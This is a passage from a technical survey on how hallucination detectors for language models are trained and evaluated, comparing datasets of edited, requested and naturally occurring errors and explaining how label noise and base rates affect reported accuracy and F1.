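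BEGIN-Adversarial had another advantage because GPT-2 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia wrote part of both the training set and the benchmark, using sources from the same test split. Even so, no critic reached 46, while individual annotators had a precision of over 95% against the majority label.

### Filled blanks and meaning graphs

In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write the errors. A program splits an article and its summary into predicates (what happened) and arguments (who, where, to whom). It then blanks out parts of the summary and gives the result to a T5 model, along with a shuffled list of the predicates and arguments. In training, the model learns to restore the original summary. To produce negatives, the program removes the correct phrases from the list, so the model has to fill the blanks with something else.

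A control word selects the type of error. With "intrinsic", the model should combine phrases from the article wrongly, and with "extrinsic", it should invent something. In one of the paper's examples, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" becomes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". The model might change the Hingis summary to "Hingis won five singles titles after testing positive for cocaine", which uses only material from the article but puts the events in the wrong order.

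Having a language model write the negatives produces many more kinds of error than a list of swaps, but some kinds are rare. GPT-4 Turbo classified only five of 1,000 such negatives as having a wrong link between events, such as a reversed order or cause. When asked for "extrinsic" errors, the model writing the negatives often reused phrases from the article instead, so only 65% of those negatives had the requested type.

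Utama and colleagues checked 200 negatives by hand and found that 86% of the intrinsic ones and 81% of the extrinsic ones were inconsistent with the article, so roughly one label in six was wrong. Sometimes the model had guessed the missing phrase correctly, and sometimes it had chosen one that meant the same. In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, the model wrote that water had nearly swallowed a firetruck, where the summary said a sinkhole had. The article describes a "water-logged sinkhole", so the altered sentence is still faithful.

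Critics can evidently learn from labels this noisy, and the Falsesum team suggested that encoders can tolerate them, but the wrong labels lower AUROC by several points. When Gekhman and colleagues had a large language model relabel 100,000 Falsesum examples without changing the text, the average AUROC of a large T5 critic rose from 80.8 to 85.3, where guessing scores 50. For a small T5 critic, it rose from 73.5 to 78.9.

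AMRFact edits a graph of a sentence's meaning instead of its words. A parser turns the summary into an Abstract Meaning Representation, in which each verb links to numbered roles for who acts and who is acted on. A program changes the graph, and another model turns it back into a sentence. The paper uses the Hingis article to illustrate five kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Altered claim | Does the article support it? |
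|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Hingis began a two-year ban after the test | Yes |
| Entity | Kournikova began the ban | No |
| Circumstance | The test was at Wimbledon in 2014 | No |
| Link between events | The ban began before the test | No |
| Outside the article | The pair will play at "this year's All England Club" | Only with outside knowledge |

The first example is mislabeled, because Hingis did begin a two-year ban after testing positive, and the article says so. The last is debatable, since the All England Club hosts Wimbledon. If even the examples chosen as illustrations have this problem, a substantial share of the automatically generated negatives could be mislabeled, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure how many are.

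They did add a filter for failed negatives. With D for the article, S⁺ for the original summary and S⁻ for the altered one, the filter keeps S⁻ only if

N(S⁺, S⁻) < 0.9 and B(D, S⁻) > −1.8

Here N is an NLI model's score for whether the original summary entails the altered one, and B is BARTScore, which measures how likely a summarisation model is to generate the altered sentence given the article. The first condition removes paraphrases, and the second removes sentences that stray too far from the article. Neither directly checks whether the article supports the altered sentence, so a claim like "Hingis began a two-year ban" could pass even if the article supports it.

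The filter still had a large effect. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over summaries from two news collections. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faithful summaries a critic accepts and the share of hallucinated ones it catches. All three critics use RoBERTa-large.

| Training data | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| Falsesum | 52.6 | 56.0 |
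| AMRFact | 61.1 | 68.2 |

Filtering FactCC's data added 8.4 points, whereas replacing it with AMRFact's added only 2.4 once both were filtered. Removing wrong labels can't explain all of the gain from filtering. The filter kept only about 9% of Falsesum's examples, although over 80% of the negatives checked by hand had the right label. It must therefore discard many good negatives too, and some of the gain may come from keeping the most plausible ones. The team also chose the thresholds on the benchmark's own validation data, which favours the filter somewhat.

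Errors in the links between events made up only 3.7% of AMRFact's data, yet removing them lowered the score by 4.8 points, more than removing any other kind of error. Of 50 errors that AMRFact's critic missed, 14 involved information from outside the article, the most common kind, and 8 of those 14 were true in the real world. One summary called the rugby player Martyn Williams a former Wales captain, which is correct but not in the article. RoBERTa may have learned the fact from its original training text. AMRFact also leaves out pronoun errors, which FactCC includes.

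*SCENE* (Fu, Godbole and Jia, 2023) uses a different filter. Its program fills random blanks in a question, then runs the result through a paraphrase detector and the model being trained. It discards the new question if the detector classifies it as a paraphrase but the model's answer changes. The rule for entailment data is simpler: a changed source becomes a negative only if the detector detects a change in meaning. With no human-made negatives to start from, this closed 56% of the gap to a model trained on the full dataset.

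### Traces of editing

An edit can make a sentence so odd that a critic can label it correctly without using the source. One of FactCC's published examples replaces the name of a football coach, Guy Luzon, with that of a French club, giving "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday". The program treats people, places and organisations as one group, so it makes swaps that a summariser is unlikely to make. It also groups dates with other numbers, and could turn "a two-year ban" into "a five ban".

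This resembles the style problem in FaithCritic's data. Utama and colleagues tested for it on three datasets by training baselines that use only the responses, without the sources. One of the datasets, DocNLI, contains summaries in which a program replaced words, names or whole sentences.

| Response-only classifier | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner label | 50.8% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
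| Average of word vectors | 60.4% | 70.4% | 56.1% |
| BiLSTM, a small network that reads words in order | 68.3% | 73.0% | 57.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 82.2% | 78.5% | 69.4% |

In DocNLI, much of the signal is in the choice of words, since a classifier that ignores word order reaches 70%. FactCC's traces are subtler: the simplest classifier detects few of them, while RoBERTa, which was trained on a great deal of normal English, detects many. They are probably odd combinations like "coach Bordeaux".

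In tests by Goyal and Durrett, a critic that could see the source reached 96.4% on held-out FactCC-style examples. The models and samples differ, but the comparison suggests that a critic could achieve about two thirds of this improvement over guessing without seeing the source.

Falsesum does better, though 69.4% is still well above chance. Some of the clues may be legitimate, such as the implausibility of many children facing federal fraud charges, so the score is only an upper limit on how much the traces help. A response-only baseline also can't detect shortcuts that involve the source. Neural Path Hunter's replacement names, for instance, never appear in the source, so a critic could flag any name missing from the source without learning to check claims about the names that do appear there.

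The simplest response-only baseline counts words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer in HaluEval and other datasets, and that length alone often matched or beat more complex detectors.

Another test is to rewrite faithful text without changing its facts. *Lost in Speech* (2026) did this with truthful Russian articles to test encoders trained on artificial hallucinations. ReMBERT flagged 35% of the original articles and all of the rewritten ones, while mDeBERTa flagged 59% of the rewritten ones and 89% of the artificial hallucinations. Both encoders still separated false from truthful human-written articles, so they had learned something about truth as well as authorship.

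### Performance on real errors

The FactCC paper reports a balanced accuracy of 74.2% for its critic on 503 sentences from real summarisers. The same encoder trained on MNLI scored 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so training on edited text was a clear advance in 2019.

Goyal and Durrett then tested similar critics on two news collections. On held-out edited sentences, a critic that judged whole sentences scored 96% for both. On real summaries, it scored 72.3% for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 50.9% for XSum, where guessing would score 50%. A critic that judged the links between pairs of words, and so used the known positions of the edits, scored 76.7% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but its 51.2% on XSum was still close to guessing.

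Much of this is because summarisers' real errors differ from FactCC's edits. In XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a strong summariser at the time, added new information, which FactCC's edits almost never do. In the other collection, most errors garbled an event while compressing or merging sentences, and the only edits of that type were pronoun swaps. Huang and colleagues concluded that the effect of such training on real summaries was "very limited".

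A mismatch between the kinds of summary used for training and testing matters even when the errors are real and labelled by people. Training on 2,000 annotated XSum summaries raised the whole-sentence critic's score on XSum from 50.9% to 65.6%, and the critic that judged word links reached 78.7%. But the best critic trained this way scored only 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern with a much larger model, T5-11B, and 100,000 training examples from each method. All the edited examples came from CNN and Daily Mail articles. ANLI is a dataset of difficult NLI examples written by people. The scores are AUROC.

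| Training data | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| ANLI and FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |

Edited examples improved performance on the articles they came from but reduced it elsewhere, even when mixed with ANLI. They could still help a developer who knows exactly which texts a critic will check.

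### Edited text in 2025 and 2026

Simple edits are still in use, especially where labelled data is scarce. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a detector for errors in translations from Sinhala to English. Its training negatives include sentences with swapped names, changed numbers, or words replaced by their opposites from a dictionary. Others reverse subject and object, so that "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager". The program skips pronouns in these reversals, because "him contacted she" would be too easy to detect. It also drops altered sentences that are too similar to the original, using a threshold that the researchers set by reading samples.

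Altered text is also used as test data. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark built partly by altering Wikipedia passages and question-answering data. The researchers first examined which kinds of names and numbers language models get wrong, then imitated those errors and checked the results for fluency and validity. Neither project uses meaning graphs or a Falsesum-style generator.

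*Mycelium* (2026), a survey of detection benchmarks, still warns that performance on artificial data may not carry over to natural failures. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained detectors that read the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B on four kinds of edit, including swapped names, changed numbers and negation. On the natural hallucinations in RAGTruth, detectors trained on a single kind of edit scored between 0.53 and 0.54, and training on all four raised the score to 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5. These detectors are not encoder critics, but the result resembles what Goyal and Durrett found on XSum.

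*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a better result from using a language model to insert errors into scientific peer reviews. A detector trained on the altered reviews found all 20 real hallucinations in a set of 1,161 reviews. It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without hallucinations, so only about one in fourteen flags was correct.

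## Negative examples written by language models or collected from their ordinary output

The methods in the previous section alter a correct text. A language model can also write the whole response, and developers turn such responses into negative examples in three main ways. Suppose the source is the news story about Martina Hingis, and the question is why she was suspended.

- A developer can ask a model for a wrong answer that sounds right. It might write that Hingis missed several drug tests.
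- A developer can delete the sentence about the positive test before asking the question, so that the model has to guess, refuse or answer from memory.
- A developer can give the model the whole story, let it answer normally, and have a person or another model check the result.

*Mycelium* calls data made in these ways synthetic, semi-natural and natural. When a developer interferes less, the errors are more like those of a model in use, but they take more work to find and label.

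### Errors on request

HaluEval is a widely used dataset of hallucinations that a model was asked to write. In its question-answering part, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote deliberately wrong answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. This part has 20,000 examples, half of them hallucinated. The label follows from the instruction, so nobody has to read an answer to label it.

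This assumes that the model followed the instruction. Chen and colleagues point out that it may not have, which puts correct answers among the negative examples. For example, a model asked for a wrong answer about Hingis could write that she failed a drug test, which the story supports. They add that the faithful class can contain hallucinations that nobody planted.

Even if every label is right, instructing a model to hallucinate may change how it writes. This may be why HaluEval's labels are so easy to predict from length and wording alone.

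### Questions without the needed facts

The negative examples in PsiloQA, one of the datasets in *Mycelium*, come from asking a model questions without the context it needs to answer them. The model makes these errors without being told to. This method relies on the model making something up when it lacks the facts, but the model may instead decline to answer, which is faithful, or remember the answer from its training.

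Answers drawn from a model's training data can be hard to label. A model trained on other text about Hingis might correctly answer that she tested positive for cocaine, which the full story supports but the shortened story doesn't. The label therefore depends on which version the developer stores as the source, and a developer who stores the full story has to check each answer against it.

Withholding facts also affects which errors appear. A model with no relevant text probably guesses more and misreads less than one given a long document. *Mycelium* warns that data made this way contains too many of the failures the set-up provokes. It gives the same warning about HaluEval-Wild, which selects real user questions likely to cause errors.

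RAGHalu's Dolly examples avoid both problems, because Zimmerman and colleagues changed only the source and no model had to write a new answer.

### Ordinary summaries labelled by a model

Gekhman and colleagues wanted natural errors without paying people to label them. Their method, TrueTeacher, has three steps:

1. Train several summarisation models of different sizes. The team used five versions of T5, from T5-small to the 11-billion-parameter T5-11B, and trained them on XSum's one-sentence summaries.
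2. Have all five models summarise the same articles, here from CNN and the Daily Mail.
3. Prompt a much larger language model, FLAN-PaLM, to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article.

One of the models summarized the story about the fire engine that sank into a sinkhole by writing that "a firefighter has rescued a truck that sank in Los Angeles, causing extensive flooding". The lone rescuer is made up, and the summary treats the flooding as a result of the sinking, although the firefighters had gone there because of reported flooding. A program that swaps names and numbers would not produce these errors.

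The method yielded about 1.4 million examples, 34% of them inconsistent. Small models supplied most of the errors. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of T5-small's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of T5-11B's. As a result, T5-small wrote 40% of the negative examples and under 10% of the faithful ones. A critic could lower its training loss by learning to recognise T5-small's style, so collecting ordinary output doesn't fully remove the authorship problem found in FaithCritic's data.

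FLAN-PaLM now assigns the labels. Ten researchers checked 100 examples, half with each label, and found 89% of the labels correct. The label was right for 98% of the summaries marked inconsistent, but for only 80% of those marked consistent. Since consistent labels are more common in the full dataset, its overall accuracy is probably nearer 86%. Falsesum's weakness is instead in its negatives, about one in six of which is actually faithful.

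A critic can still outperform the model that labelled its data. T5-11B, trained on all the TrueTeacher examples and the NLI dataset ANLI, reached an average AUROC of 87.8, against 84.9 for FLAN-PaLM, the labelling model, which is about 50 times as large. Gekhman and colleagues also had FLAN-PaLM recheck its own labels, which made the remaining labels more accurate but did not improve the critic.

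### Is it the text or the labels?

With 100,000 examples from each method, only TrueTeacher's data helped on both news collections. A T5-11B critic trained on it alone scored 86.2 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 85.7 on XSum summaries. Falsesum's critic was slightly better on CNN and Daily Mail but 16 points worse on XSum. Gekhman and colleagues attribute the difference to TrueTeacher's use of real model output.

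Similarity in style may also explain some of TrueTeacher's 16-point lead over Falsesum on XSum. TrueTeacher's articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, but the models that summarised them were trained on XSum. Its critic was therefore trained on 100,000 summaries in something like XSum's style, although the paper treats XSum as out-of-domain for every method.

A second experiment tested the effect of the text's origin separately from the effect of label accuracy. The team relabelled Falsesum's altered summaries with FLAN-PaLM, and also flipped some of TrueTeacher's labels at random until they were about as inaccurate as Falsesum's. All the critics in the table were also trained on ANLI. The scores are average AUROC for T5-11B, with T5-base in brackets.

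| | Labels as accurate as Falsesum's | FLAN-PaLM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Altered human summaries | 80.8 (73.5) | 85.3 (78.9) |
| Ordinary model summaries | 85.5 (79.1) | 86.4 (81.9) |

Improving either the text or the labels adds nearly five points for T5-11B, so Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the two matter about equally. But once the labels are good, switching from altered to ordinary summaries adds only 1.1 points for T5-11B and 3.0 for T5-base. For a large critic, then, altered text seems to hurt performance mostly through its wrong labels, which a developer can fix without collecting new text.

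The left-hand column may also overstate the advantage of ordinary summaries. Random label flips affect easy and hard examples alike, and a critic can average them out. Falsesum's wrong labels fall on edits that happened to keep the meaning, so they consistently train the critic to treat paraphrases as errors.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, applied the same remedy to manufactured data rather than ordinary output. Their critic, which has 8 billion parameters and explains its verdicts, was trained on 52,000 examples from ANLI and from synthetic data made for an earlier critic, FactCG. For the first stage of training, DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled each example again and wrote an explanation, and the team discarded every example whose new label differed from the existing one. A second filter kept examples whose explanations made the correct label easier to predict, and a third kept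 those that helped with several different kinds of case. About 28,000 examples remained.

The finished critic averaged a macro F1 of 86.4 on 12 datasets. The average fell to 81.2 without any filtering and to 83.5 when only the label check was removed. DeepSeek's agreement with a label does not prove that the label is correct, and discarding the examples where it disagrees also removes correctly labelled ones that it got wrong. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the check can leave too many easy examples. Their diversity filter is meant to compensate, and removing it lowered the score by 1.4 points.

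### TRIVIA+ and the cost of human labels

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ from ordinary language model answers labelled by people. They took questions and reference texts from five existing datasets covering web searches, Wikipedia, medical documents and reasoning about paragraphs. A commercial model, which they could not name for legal reasons, answered the questions first. To avoid paying people to read mostly correct answers, they kept only the questions where this model's answer shared very few words with the known correct one (a ROUGE score below 0.1). Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered the same questions.

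The filter changes no answers, so the hallucinations are still natural, but it does change how often they appear. Of the 3,224 responses in the dataset, 1,123 (35%) are hallucinated, and this share is a poor guide to how often the three models hallucinate in general. The filter could also have favoured blatant errors. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that detectors' AUROC varied by at most 0.05 with the amount of overlap.

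After two rounds of training, eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. For about a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. The team then dropped several annotators whom a statistical model had identified as unreliable, and three people labelled each of the remaining examples.

One case from the guidelines shows why this work is slow. An answer about a water polo match says that the American team scored on three of its five extra-player shots. The source breaks off after "scoring on 3", before giving the number of attempts. The correct label is "Not Mentioned", but an annotator who skims the passage will see the same sentence in both texts and probably mark it as supported.

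A single trained annotator was right only about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. A language model that labelled whole TRIVIA+ answers matched the final human labels in 74.9% of cases, so it was about as reliable as one trained person. Human labels are more reliable here largely because several people vote.

### Requested and natural hallucinations compared

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B as a hallucination detector on three datasets: HaluEval, the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and TRIVIA+. They also prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge the same responses without training it. F1 is for the hallucinated class. Balanced accuracy is easier to compare across these datasets because the proportion of hallucinated responses differs between them. Where the paper does not report balanced accuracy, it is calculated from the published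 scores.

| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of hallucinations | On request | Ordinary answers | Ordinary answers |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B: F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B: balanced accuracy | 99.6% | 81% | 74% |
| Prompted Claude: F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Prompted Claude: balanced accuracy | 81.5% | 82.5% | 76.6% |

The F1 scores for Mistral are all somewhat inflated because the team chose each threshold on the test set, but the gap between HaluEval and the other two is far too large for that to matter.

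These datasets differ in more than origin. HaluEval's sources are much shorter, with a median of 321 characters compared with 2,800 for TRIVIA+. All its hallucinated answers come from one model, whereas RAGTruth uses six models and TRIVIA+ three. HaluEval is also by far the largest, so Mistral had more training data.

Fine-tuned Mistral beat Claude, which was not fine-tuned, by 18 points on HaluEval and trailed it slightly on the other two datasets. Claude's balanced accuracy was no higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, which suggests that Mistral's lead isn't simply due to HaluEval having more blatant errors or short sources that are easier to check. HaluEval seems to contain a regularity that a model can learn from thousands of labelled examples but that doesn't help a judge comparing an answer with its source. This regularity may be a characteristic style that language models adopt when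 asked to write hallucinations.

Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in the vectors of a DeBERTa encoder already trained on NLI. They used the training labels to fit a projection of these vectors onto two dimensions, then plotted the test examples. HaluEval's hallucinated answers form groups apart from the correct ones, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are mixed in with the faithful answers. Overlap in such a plot is weaker evidence than separation, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separable in the full vectors. Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.871 on RAGTruth, so a detector can learn much of the distinction on that dataset.

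These results don't directly measure transfer, because each detector was trained and tested on the same dataset. A score of 0.996 shows that HaluEval is easy to learn, but it doesn't show that a critic trained on HaluEval fails on other datasets. Chen and colleagues leave tests across datasets to future work. The closest evidence comes from RAGHalu, where adding HaluEval to the training data neither helped nor hurt performance on real customer service data.

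### Wrong labels in training and testing

TRIVIA+ includes four sets of deliberately imperfect labels so that developers can measure the effect of labelling errors. The first set comes from a language model. For the second, Chen and colleagues picked annotators at random and replaced the final labels with their votes wherever they had dissented, to simulate poorly trained annotators. The third replaces randomly chosen labels with a dissenting vote, and the fourth flips labels at random. In the last three sets, about 15% of the labels are wrong.

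The table shows two experiments. In the first, Mistral was trained on each set of labels and tested on the correct labels. In the second, Claude was given three worked examples and judged the test answers, and the team scored its judgments against each set of labels. Each cell gives F1 and accuracy.

| Labels | Mistral trained on them | Claude scored against them |
|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.663, 72.7% | 0.692, 73.8% |
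| From a language model | 0.643, 70.1% | 0.929, 93.0% |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.638, 69.8% | 0.682, 71.6% |
| Random dissenting votes | 0.632, 68.4% | 0.636, 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631, 73.2% | 0.613, 65.6% |

Wrong training labels lowered Mistral's F1 by 0.02 to 0.03. That is a modest drop when at least 15% of the labels are wrong, and it agrees with what Utama and colleagues suggested about how well critics trained on Falsesum tolerate such errors. The paper's results show no clear difference in F1 between random errors and errors concentrated on particular kinds of example, although its introduction stresses that concentrated errors do more harm. Random flips did not lower accuracy. The paper gives only one figure per condition, so differences this small could be due to chance.

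Bad test labels are more dangerous. Claude's accuracy rises from 73.8% to 93.0% when the same answers are scored against a language model's labels. Those labels came from the same prompt that Claude received as a judge, and their accuracy, 74.9%, equals Claude's own without worked examples, so Claude was probably being compared with itself. A test like this measures how consistent a model is, and counts its mistakes as correct because the labels repeat them.

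Mistral's F1 also rose against the model-made labels, from 0.663 to 0.708, but its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.5%. F1 probably rose because the judge flagged close to half of the answers, whereas people flagged 35%, and F1 for the hallucinated class tends to rise when that class grows. A developer who looked only at F1 would overestimate the detector.

So a critic can learn from a model's labels, as TrueTeacher also shows, but its test labels should come from people, or at least from a model unrelated to the critic and its training data.

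### Planted errors and genuine ones

HalluPeer's detector is the best-documented case of a critic learning from planted errors to detect genuine ones. Its data consists of human-written reviews of machine-learning papers in which a language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote individual sentences. The model's instructions cover 205 specific kinds of error, such as a changed citation year. A check discards any rewritten sentence that means the same as the original. The check doesn't use the paper under review, so the labels still depend on the assumption that the original sentence was right and any different claim is wrong.

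The genuine errors were mistakes in real reviews from one conference, NeurIPS 2024. One reviewer, for instance, wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2. Because reviewers made these errors, the result may not apply to hallucinations that a model produces while doing its ordinary task.

Two experts checked all 1,161 reviews against the papers, and each review counts as one example. The detector, a version of Qwen3-32B trained only on planted errors from another conference, found all 20 reviews with genuine errors. It also wrongly flagged 252 reviews, a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, so its precision was 20 / (20 + 252), or 7.4%. Precision was low mostly because errors were rare. Even the detector's lower false-alarm rate on planted data, about 13%, would have given a precision of only about 10% here.

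*HalluPeer* also reports results for the same model without training, which help show how much of this success came from the planted errors. The false-alarm rates for planted errors are calculated from the published scores.

| Qwen3-32B | Planted errors: caught / false alarms | Genuine errors: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 61% / about 35% | 95% / 29.5% |
| Trained on planted errors | 85% / about 13% | 100% / 22.1% |

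The untrained model already found 19 of the 20 genuine errors. After training on planted errors, it found all 20 and raised 85 fewer false alarms. Its balanced accuracy rose by about 6 points on genuine errors and 23 on planted ones, so a test on planted errors would have overstated the benefit nearly fourfold. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B found 16 genuine errors after training, up from 14, and its false alarms fell from 34.0% to 23.1%.

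The genuine errors also seem to have been easier to detect than the planted ones, since the untrained model caught 95% of the genuine errors and only 61% of the planted ones. This may be because experts checking a review against a long technical paper mostly notice the conspicuous mistakes. Any error they missed would count as a false alarm if the detector flagged it. This probably did not happen often, because when experts inspected 200 of the detector's flags in a larger set of reviews, they confirmed only 11. Some of the false alarms occurred where reviewers had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

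Twenty errors are too few to establish a perfect detection rate, because a detector that misses one error in ten would still find all 20 about 12% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, a strong general model prompted without training, made a very different mix of mistakes, missing three of the 20 errors and raising only three false alarms.

*HalluPeer* includes a good check on style. When two other language models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were used to plant the errors, the detector's F1 on whole reviews changed by no more than about 0.02, so it had not simply learned to recognise Qwen's phrasing. It might still have learned to recognise model-written sentences inside human reviews, whichever model wrote them. Reviewers wrote the genuine errors themselves, so those errors would not give this clue, which may be one reason training helped less on them.

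### When manufactured negatives carry over

The survey *Mycelium* bases its warning about synthetic data on how the datasets were made. Its only experiment concerns ways to score the position of an error, so it does not show how large the loss from using synthetic data is.

Other results show that manufactured data can work well. On claims from RAGTruth, whose hallucinations occurred naturally, Si and colleagues report a macro F1 of 86.8 for FaithLens and 86.9 for MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on 35,000 examples generated with Llama-3.1-405B. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model on which FaithLens is built scored 52.0 before training. Mistral's 0.671 on RAGTruth came from a different test, since Si and colleagues used single claims from a cleaned version of the data and averaged F1 over both classes. Averaged in the same way, Mistral's score would be about 0.80.

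By contrast, the detectors that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on four simple kinds of edit barely beat guessing on RAGTruth. This may be partly because they work differently from FaithLens, but their training data was also much less varied. It contained only four kinds of mistake, while FaithLens learned from human-written NLI examples, generated documents and questions that require several facts.

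Manufactured negatives therefore seem most likely to help a critic detect genuine errors when someone has checked the labels against the source, when faithful and hallucinated examples come from the same kind of writer, and when the errors and texts resemble those the critic will be used on. HaluEval falls short on matching the writers, and Falsesum on checking the labels. Falsesum also falls short on resemblance when tested on XSum. HalluPeer's training and test data match well because both are reviews of machine-learning papers, and its detector improved on genuine errors.

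No experiment described here isolates the effect of where the negative examples come from. To do that, one model would have to write both requested and ordinary hallucinations from the same questions and sources, and the same annotators would have to label them all. Two critics, each trained on the same number of examples of one kind, could then be compared on the same test set of ordinary output. Until someone runs that experiment, a developer with manufactured training data can run a partial test by having people label a few hundred ordinary responses from the system the critic will check, then comparing the critic's performance on them before and after training.

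## What accuracy and F1 report when one label is rare

Once people have labelled a few hundred ordinary responses, a developer can fill in the critic's confusion table. The scores computed from it depend on both the critic and the base rate, the share of responses that are hallucinated. Of the 1,161 peer reviews that HalluPeer's experts checked, only 20 contained genuine errors. A program that never flagged anything would be 98.3% accurate on those reviews, while HalluPeer's trained detector was 78.3% accurate even though it found all 20 errors.

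### Critics that always give the same answer

The scores of a critic that ignores its input show the effect of the base rate. Let *s* be the base rate as a fraction. If the critic always answers "hallucinated", a share *s* of its answers are true positives and the rest are false positives, so its precision is *s*. Its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2s / (1 + s) for the hallucinated class. It never answers "faithful", so its F1 for that class is zero. The same reasoning gives the scores for a critic that always answers "faithful".

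| Score | Always "hallucinated" | Always "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | s | 1 − s |
| F1, hallucinated class | 2s / (1 + s) | 0 |
| F1, faithful class | 0 | 2(1 − s) / (2 − s) |
| Macro F1 | s / (1 + s) | (1 − s) / (2 − s) |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |

If one response in ten is hallucinated, a critic that always answers "faithful" has 90% accuracy and an F1 of 0.95 for the faithful class. Its F1 for the hallucinated class is zero, which brings its macro F1 down to 0.47. A paper could therefore report an F1 of 0.95 for a critic that detects no hallucinations.

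Flagging responses at random does no better than these constant answers. If a critic flags a random share *q* of responses, its precision is *s*, its recall is *q*, and its F1 for the hallucinated class is 2sq / (s + q). F1 rises with *q*, so a critic that ignores what the responses say gets its best F1 by flagging all of them. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests one commercial model as a detector of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including hallucination, and uses the F1 from flagging everything as a baseline. Few of the critic papers discussed so far do the same.

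### The same critic at different base rates

F1 leaves out true negatives, which is why it changes when the other class becomes the positive one. It also changes with the base rate, even if the critic stays the same. Let *c* be the share of hallucinated responses that a critic catches and *w* the share of faithful responses that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = sc / (sc + (1 − s)w)

F1 = 2sc / (s + sc + (1 − s)w)

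If 100 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, a critic that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the faithful ones raises 80 correct flags and 180 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its flags are right. The last column of the table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the critic's labels and the annotators', where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Base rate | Precision | F1, hallucinated | F1, faithful | Macro F1 | MCC |
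|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Balanced accuracy and plain accuracy are both 80% in every row, but plain accuracy matches only because this critic makes errors at the same rate in both classes. At a base rate of 1%, its F1 is 0.07 if the rare class is treated as positive and 0.89 if the common class is.

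The calculation assumes that *c* and *w* stay fixed, but they may not, because the responses within each class can become harder or easier to classify. In an evaluation by Dziri and colleagues, FaithCritic flagged 46.5% of the replies from a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, and human judges found 55.8% of a sample hallucinated. For a T5 model trained on FaithDial with an extra contrastive loss, FaithCritic flagged 1.4% and the judges found 19.9% hallucinated. Even if every flag was correct, the critic caught only about 7% of the second model's hallucinations, whereas it could have caught up to 83% of the first model's. A lower base rate can't explain a difference that large, so the second model's hallucinations must have been much harder for this critic to detect.

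### FaithCritic's score on BEGIN

On the final version of BEGIN, 70.1% of responses are not attributable to the source, so a critic that always gives that answer is 70.1% accurate. Its F1 for that class is 2 × 0.701 / 1.701, or 82.4%. Its F1 is zero for the other two classes, so its macro F1 over the three is 27.5%. If generic responses are also counted as hallucinated, leaving two classes, a critic that always answers "hallucinated" is 76.5% accurate and has a macro F1 of 43.3%, even though it still doesn't distinguish between responses.

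FaithCritic's published score on BEGIN is 71.6%. This score appears as F1 in the FaithDial abstract, but as accuracy in the heading of the results table and in McGill-NLP's model card, which gives 71.56. Both labels could be correct, because micro-averaged F1 over all classes equals accuracy when each response has exactly one label. Micro F1 adds up the counts for all classes before computing a single score, and each error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. With *C* correct answers and *E* errors, micro F1 is therefore 2C / (2C + E + E), which simplifies to C / (C + E), the accuracy. However, a reader who sees "F1" in an abstract will probably expect a metric less sensitive to the larger class.

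It is harder to tell what to compare 71.6% with, because the paper doesn't state how Dziri and colleagues reduced BEGIN's labels to two, and the version of BEGIN is uncertain. An earlier draft of the FaithDial paper has the same scores and lists BEGIN under its 2021 title, which suggests the first version, but the published paper cites the 2022 version. The table covers the six possibilities, using the label shares given earlier (for the first version, those of the development set). Its last column gives the balanced accuracies consistent with an accuracy of 71.6%.

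| BEGIN version and treatment of generic responses | Accuracy of the best constant answer | FaithCritic's lead | Possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, as hallucinated | 66.4% | +5.2 | 58–79% |
| First, as faithful | 61.1% | +10.5 | 63–77% |
| First, left out | 53.7% | +17.9 | 69–74% |
| Final, as hallucinated | 76.5% | −4.9 | 47–81% |
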